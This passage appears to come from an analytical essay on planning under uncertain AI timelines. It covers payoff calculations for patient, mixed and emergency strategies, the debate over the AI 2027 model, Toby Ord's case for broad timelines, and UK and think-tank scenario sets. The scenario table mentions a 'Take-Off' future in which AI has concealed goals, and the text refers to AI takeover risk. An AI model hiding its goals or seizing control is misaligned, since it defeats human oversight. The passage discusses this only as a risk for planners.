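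The mixed plan has the highest expected payoff when the chance of early AI is between about 17% and 57%. The patient plan is best below that range, and the emergency plan is best above it. At 20%, the mixed plan leads by only 0.2, so a small change in the numbers could reverse the result.

The mixed plan does well because half the effort achieves more than half the benefit. If benefits were proportional to effort, it would score 6 with early AI and 2.5 with late AI. Its higher scores make sense if the first work in each direction does the most good. The first draft of an emergency law, for example, is probably worth more than the tenth. But the two halves could also interfere with each other. If the mixed plan achieved only 5 with early AI and 3 with late AI, it would not be the best choice at any probability of early AI, and its largest regret would be 5, no better than the emergency plan's.

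### Is waiting the safe choice?

The physicist who criticized the timelines model behind *AI 2027* was mainly worried about how people would use it. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* ends by objecting to people "basing life decisions" on toy models. It recommends plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warns against actions that could backfire badly.

In *The practical value of flawed models*, a writer who works on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but disputed this advice. People who ignore a bad model still act on some model, usually an unstated assumption that they should stay in their current job. That assumption works well in ordinary times, but it could go very wrong if AI is about to put many people out of work or help someone build a biological weapon.

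The writer also looked for decisions that people had based on *AI 2027*. Some had moved into AI safety, some were saving more, and others were saving less to donate. Some had put off having children, starting a doctorate or buying a house. The writer considered all of these reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage if AI came late. The lack of irreversible damage holds for savings and probably for careers, but less clearly for children, since a couple in their late thirties who wait five years may no longer be able to have them.

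The writer doubted that robust plans exist in governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or ally with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty years might build up expertise in industry or a federal agency. Someone who tries some of each may do badly in both cases, like the mixed plan that scores only 5 and 3. The choice between the two pure plans then depends on whether the chance of early AI is above or below 38%. Even a flawed forecast could be useful to someone whose estimate is close to that threshold.

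The best counterargument is that false alarms may harm governance more than missed ones. A government that passes emergency rules for a crisis that never comes may not listen to the next warning, and the people who asked for the rules may lose their influence. Suppose this lowers the original mixed plan's score by one point if AI comes late, so that it scores 7 if AI comes early and 3 if it comes late. Its expected payoff at a 20% chance of early AI falls from 4.6 to 3.8, and the patient plan does better. The mixed plan is then best only if the chance of early AI is between 29% and 50%. Even a loss of a quarter of a point would bring it level with the patient plan at 20%.

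*The practical value of flawed models* grants that this case is potentially strong, but says it depends entirely on the real payoffs. Nobody has measured them. It's easy to list the harms that could follow from a missed warning, but much harder to say how much credibility a wrong warning destroys or how long that credibility takes to recover. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2028, the reaction to *AI 2027* that year will provide some evidence.

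Readers of the exchange also disagreed about whether a flawed model is better than none. One had worked for over a decade on forecasts of new technology, including the kind of report that executives buy for $5,000, and put *AI 2027* in the top 1% for quality. But this reader added that people who simply believe such a report's conclusion tend to regret it, and that they get more from changing its assumptions and seeing what follows. On another forum, a participant recalled an economics paper on government debt that was used to justify austerity across Europe, and that became much less convincing after others corrected a spreadsheet error. The participant argued that a formal model can do more harm than an honest guess, because people find its numbers more convincing than they should.

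A third view was that planners should use a wide range of models, including some in which progress stalls, and give the one behind *AI 2027* very little weight. Planners then don't have to choose between trusting that model and ignoring it, but they still have to decide how little weight to give it. A defender of the model made a similar point about the physicist's advice, arguing that it's hard to make a plan robust to extreme uncertainty without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility is.

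### Planning for next year and for 2050

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people shouldn't take sides between early and late dates for transformative AI. By this he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he argued that when well-informed experts have disagreed for so long, everyone should spread their probability over decades. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

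He pointed out that even Kokotajlo, who is famous for early dates, had a wide distribution. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive in the current American presidential term at 28%, in the next term at 35%, in the one after that at 13%, and later still at 24%. Someone who planned only for the next term because it was the most likely would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but planning for a single term still has the same problem.

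Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Experts give the volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year. They also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but the mayor can't use that as an excuse to carry on as normal. He can't wait until the experts are sure either, because by then the lava may be on its way.

Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI. He worries less that people already working on AI safety will neglect it, and suspects they may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. As a result, they may undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. A book takes about five years from first plan to influence. Ord gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it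 would otherwise have had. He once thought it might be too late to write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, but is now glad he wrote it.

The calculation for the book leaves out what else its author could do with those five years. Ord accepts that work on AI safety is more valuable now, while few people do it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option would normally take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they take AI into account.

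Late AI would also arrive in a less familiar world. By 2035 America will have had at least two more presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies may have failed. Export controls may have pushed China into building a chip industry that overtakes the West's. Ord therefore recommends relying less on plans tailored to today's politics, compromising less to please whoever is in charge now, and avoiding statements that would discredit the speaker if AI took longer. He expects *AI 2027* to have this last problem.

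In a reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter accepted the wide timeline distributions but still thought most people should work on scenarios where AI arrives early. The commenter considered these scenarios more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. They also expected work aimed at early AI to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late AI would be if it came early.

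Accepting this last claim would change the payoff table. If the emergency plan scored 2 instead of 0 when AI came late, it would beat the original mixed plan whenever the chance of early AI was above 40%, down from 57%. The commenter's 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years then favours the emergency plan, while Ord's 20% favours the mixed plan. They forecast slightly different events, but the gap is large enough to explain most of their disagreement about what to do.

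Another forum post, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, argues that people may be able to reduce the risk of an AI takeover more if AI comes late, because money, researchers and knowledge all grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for ten years, the community would have 2.6 to 9.3 times its current resources. But the growth may well not continue, because the community could lose supporters after a false alarm.

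### Five futures instead of one

Planners can use a set of contrasting scenarios instead of spreading probability over many dates. The British Government Office for Science published its latest set for AI in June 2026. The scenarios cover six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and has access to it, whether it is secure, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces, and how far countries cooperate.

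The method dates from the office's first set in 2023, which had five uncertainties. Each had two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. The team removed those that didn't make sense together, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the team separated job losses from adoption, rewrote the evidence and scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. The five new scenarios are:

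| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Has slowed | Limited use, little extra growth, job losses mostly in a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | Has slowed | Freely available models nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Has continued | An economic boom in which people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Has continued | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad |
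| Take-Off | Has accelerated sharply | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and has concealed goals |

Take-Off, one of GO-Science's five scenarios, is close to the plot of *AI 2027*, though its most powerful systems arrive from 2029. British officials can test their policies against it without having to believe it will happen, and GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any of the five is. GO-Science also assumes that the British government does nothing in response, so that officials can add their own policy and work out what would change.

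For *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest into five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates.

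A set of scenarios like this makes it harder to overlook a future in which a policy would fail. A large retraining programme might be essential in Transformation Economy and a waste of money in Slow Burn. An official who has read both could design a small programme that expands automatically if unemployment rises, which someone who had read only *AI 2027* might not think of.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, recommends this method because experts and forecasters have struggled to predict AI, but it concedes that most strategies will succeed in some scenarios and fail in others. Planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely. If nobody assigns probabilities, they may treat all five scenarios as equally likely without noticing. That would give Take-Off a 20% chance, or 25% if the team had left out one of the slow scenarios.

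Readers also can't judge how likely a future is from whether a set of scenarios includes it. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, though it didn't think they were improbable. It considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of scenarios.

Any short list of scenarios also leaves out nearly every combination of factors. Convergence Analysis describes one study whose 14 factors could combine in more than 15 million ways. Planners who examined each factor separately would miss how the factors interact. For example, most people worried about AI would prefer AGI to come later and to be easy to make safe. But if it is easy to make safe, they might want it sooner.

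Contrasting scenarios are also harder to check than a single best guess. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is evidence against that scenario but not against the centre's judgement, because the centre never predicted a plateau. A set that covers slow, steady and rapid progress will contain a scenario that looks right whatever happens. Because its writers can't be as wrong as the *AI 2027* team, they can't learn as much from their mistakes.

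GO-Science could fix much of this by publishing a probability for each of its three paths of AI progress. Officials would know how much weight to give Take-Off, and anyone could check the forecast in 2030. The office has some reason not to publish them, since officials might then read only the most likely scenario.

### Do contrasting scenarios improve decisions?

There is little evidence about whether scenario planning works, even though companies have used it for decades. The World Economic Forum (2023) listed several benefits that research attributes to corporate foresight, including more flexible decisions and better performance, but noted that few people had tested these benefits empirically.

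Supporters of scenario planning often rely on individual stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how the delivery company UPS acquired more than 3,500 American retail locations in 2001. Its managers had considered four scenarios and decided to invest in shops because of one, a deregulated global market called "Brave New World". The scenario clearly affected the decision, but it is harder to know whether UPS would have bought the shops anyway or would have done better spending the money elsewhere.

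Broader studies have a similar problem. Phadnis (2017) discusses a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful companies may have more time and money for such exercises. In 2004, even Paul Schoemaker, who wrote the three most cited articles on scenario planning, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal".

There is better evidence that scenarios change people's minds. Using scenarios affected executives' judgements about long-term decisions, according to a summary of the research in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*. But the researchers tested only a single use, not whether executives who kept using scenarios got better at such decisions. Scenarios can also make judgements worse, as they did for Tetlock's experts.

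Governments have the same gap in their evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on how well scenarios work, found that scenarios are more credible when policymakers help write them. It also identified where researchers still need evidence. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its first set of AI scenarios and that demand remains steady, but officials might enjoy a workshop without changing their policy.

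A department could test whether scenario workshops are useful by writing down its preferred policy and its reasons before each one, then recording what it chose afterwards. If it did this for twenty policies and changed none of them, it would have good reason to spend the time on something else. If it changed several, it could check in 2030 whether the changes had helped.
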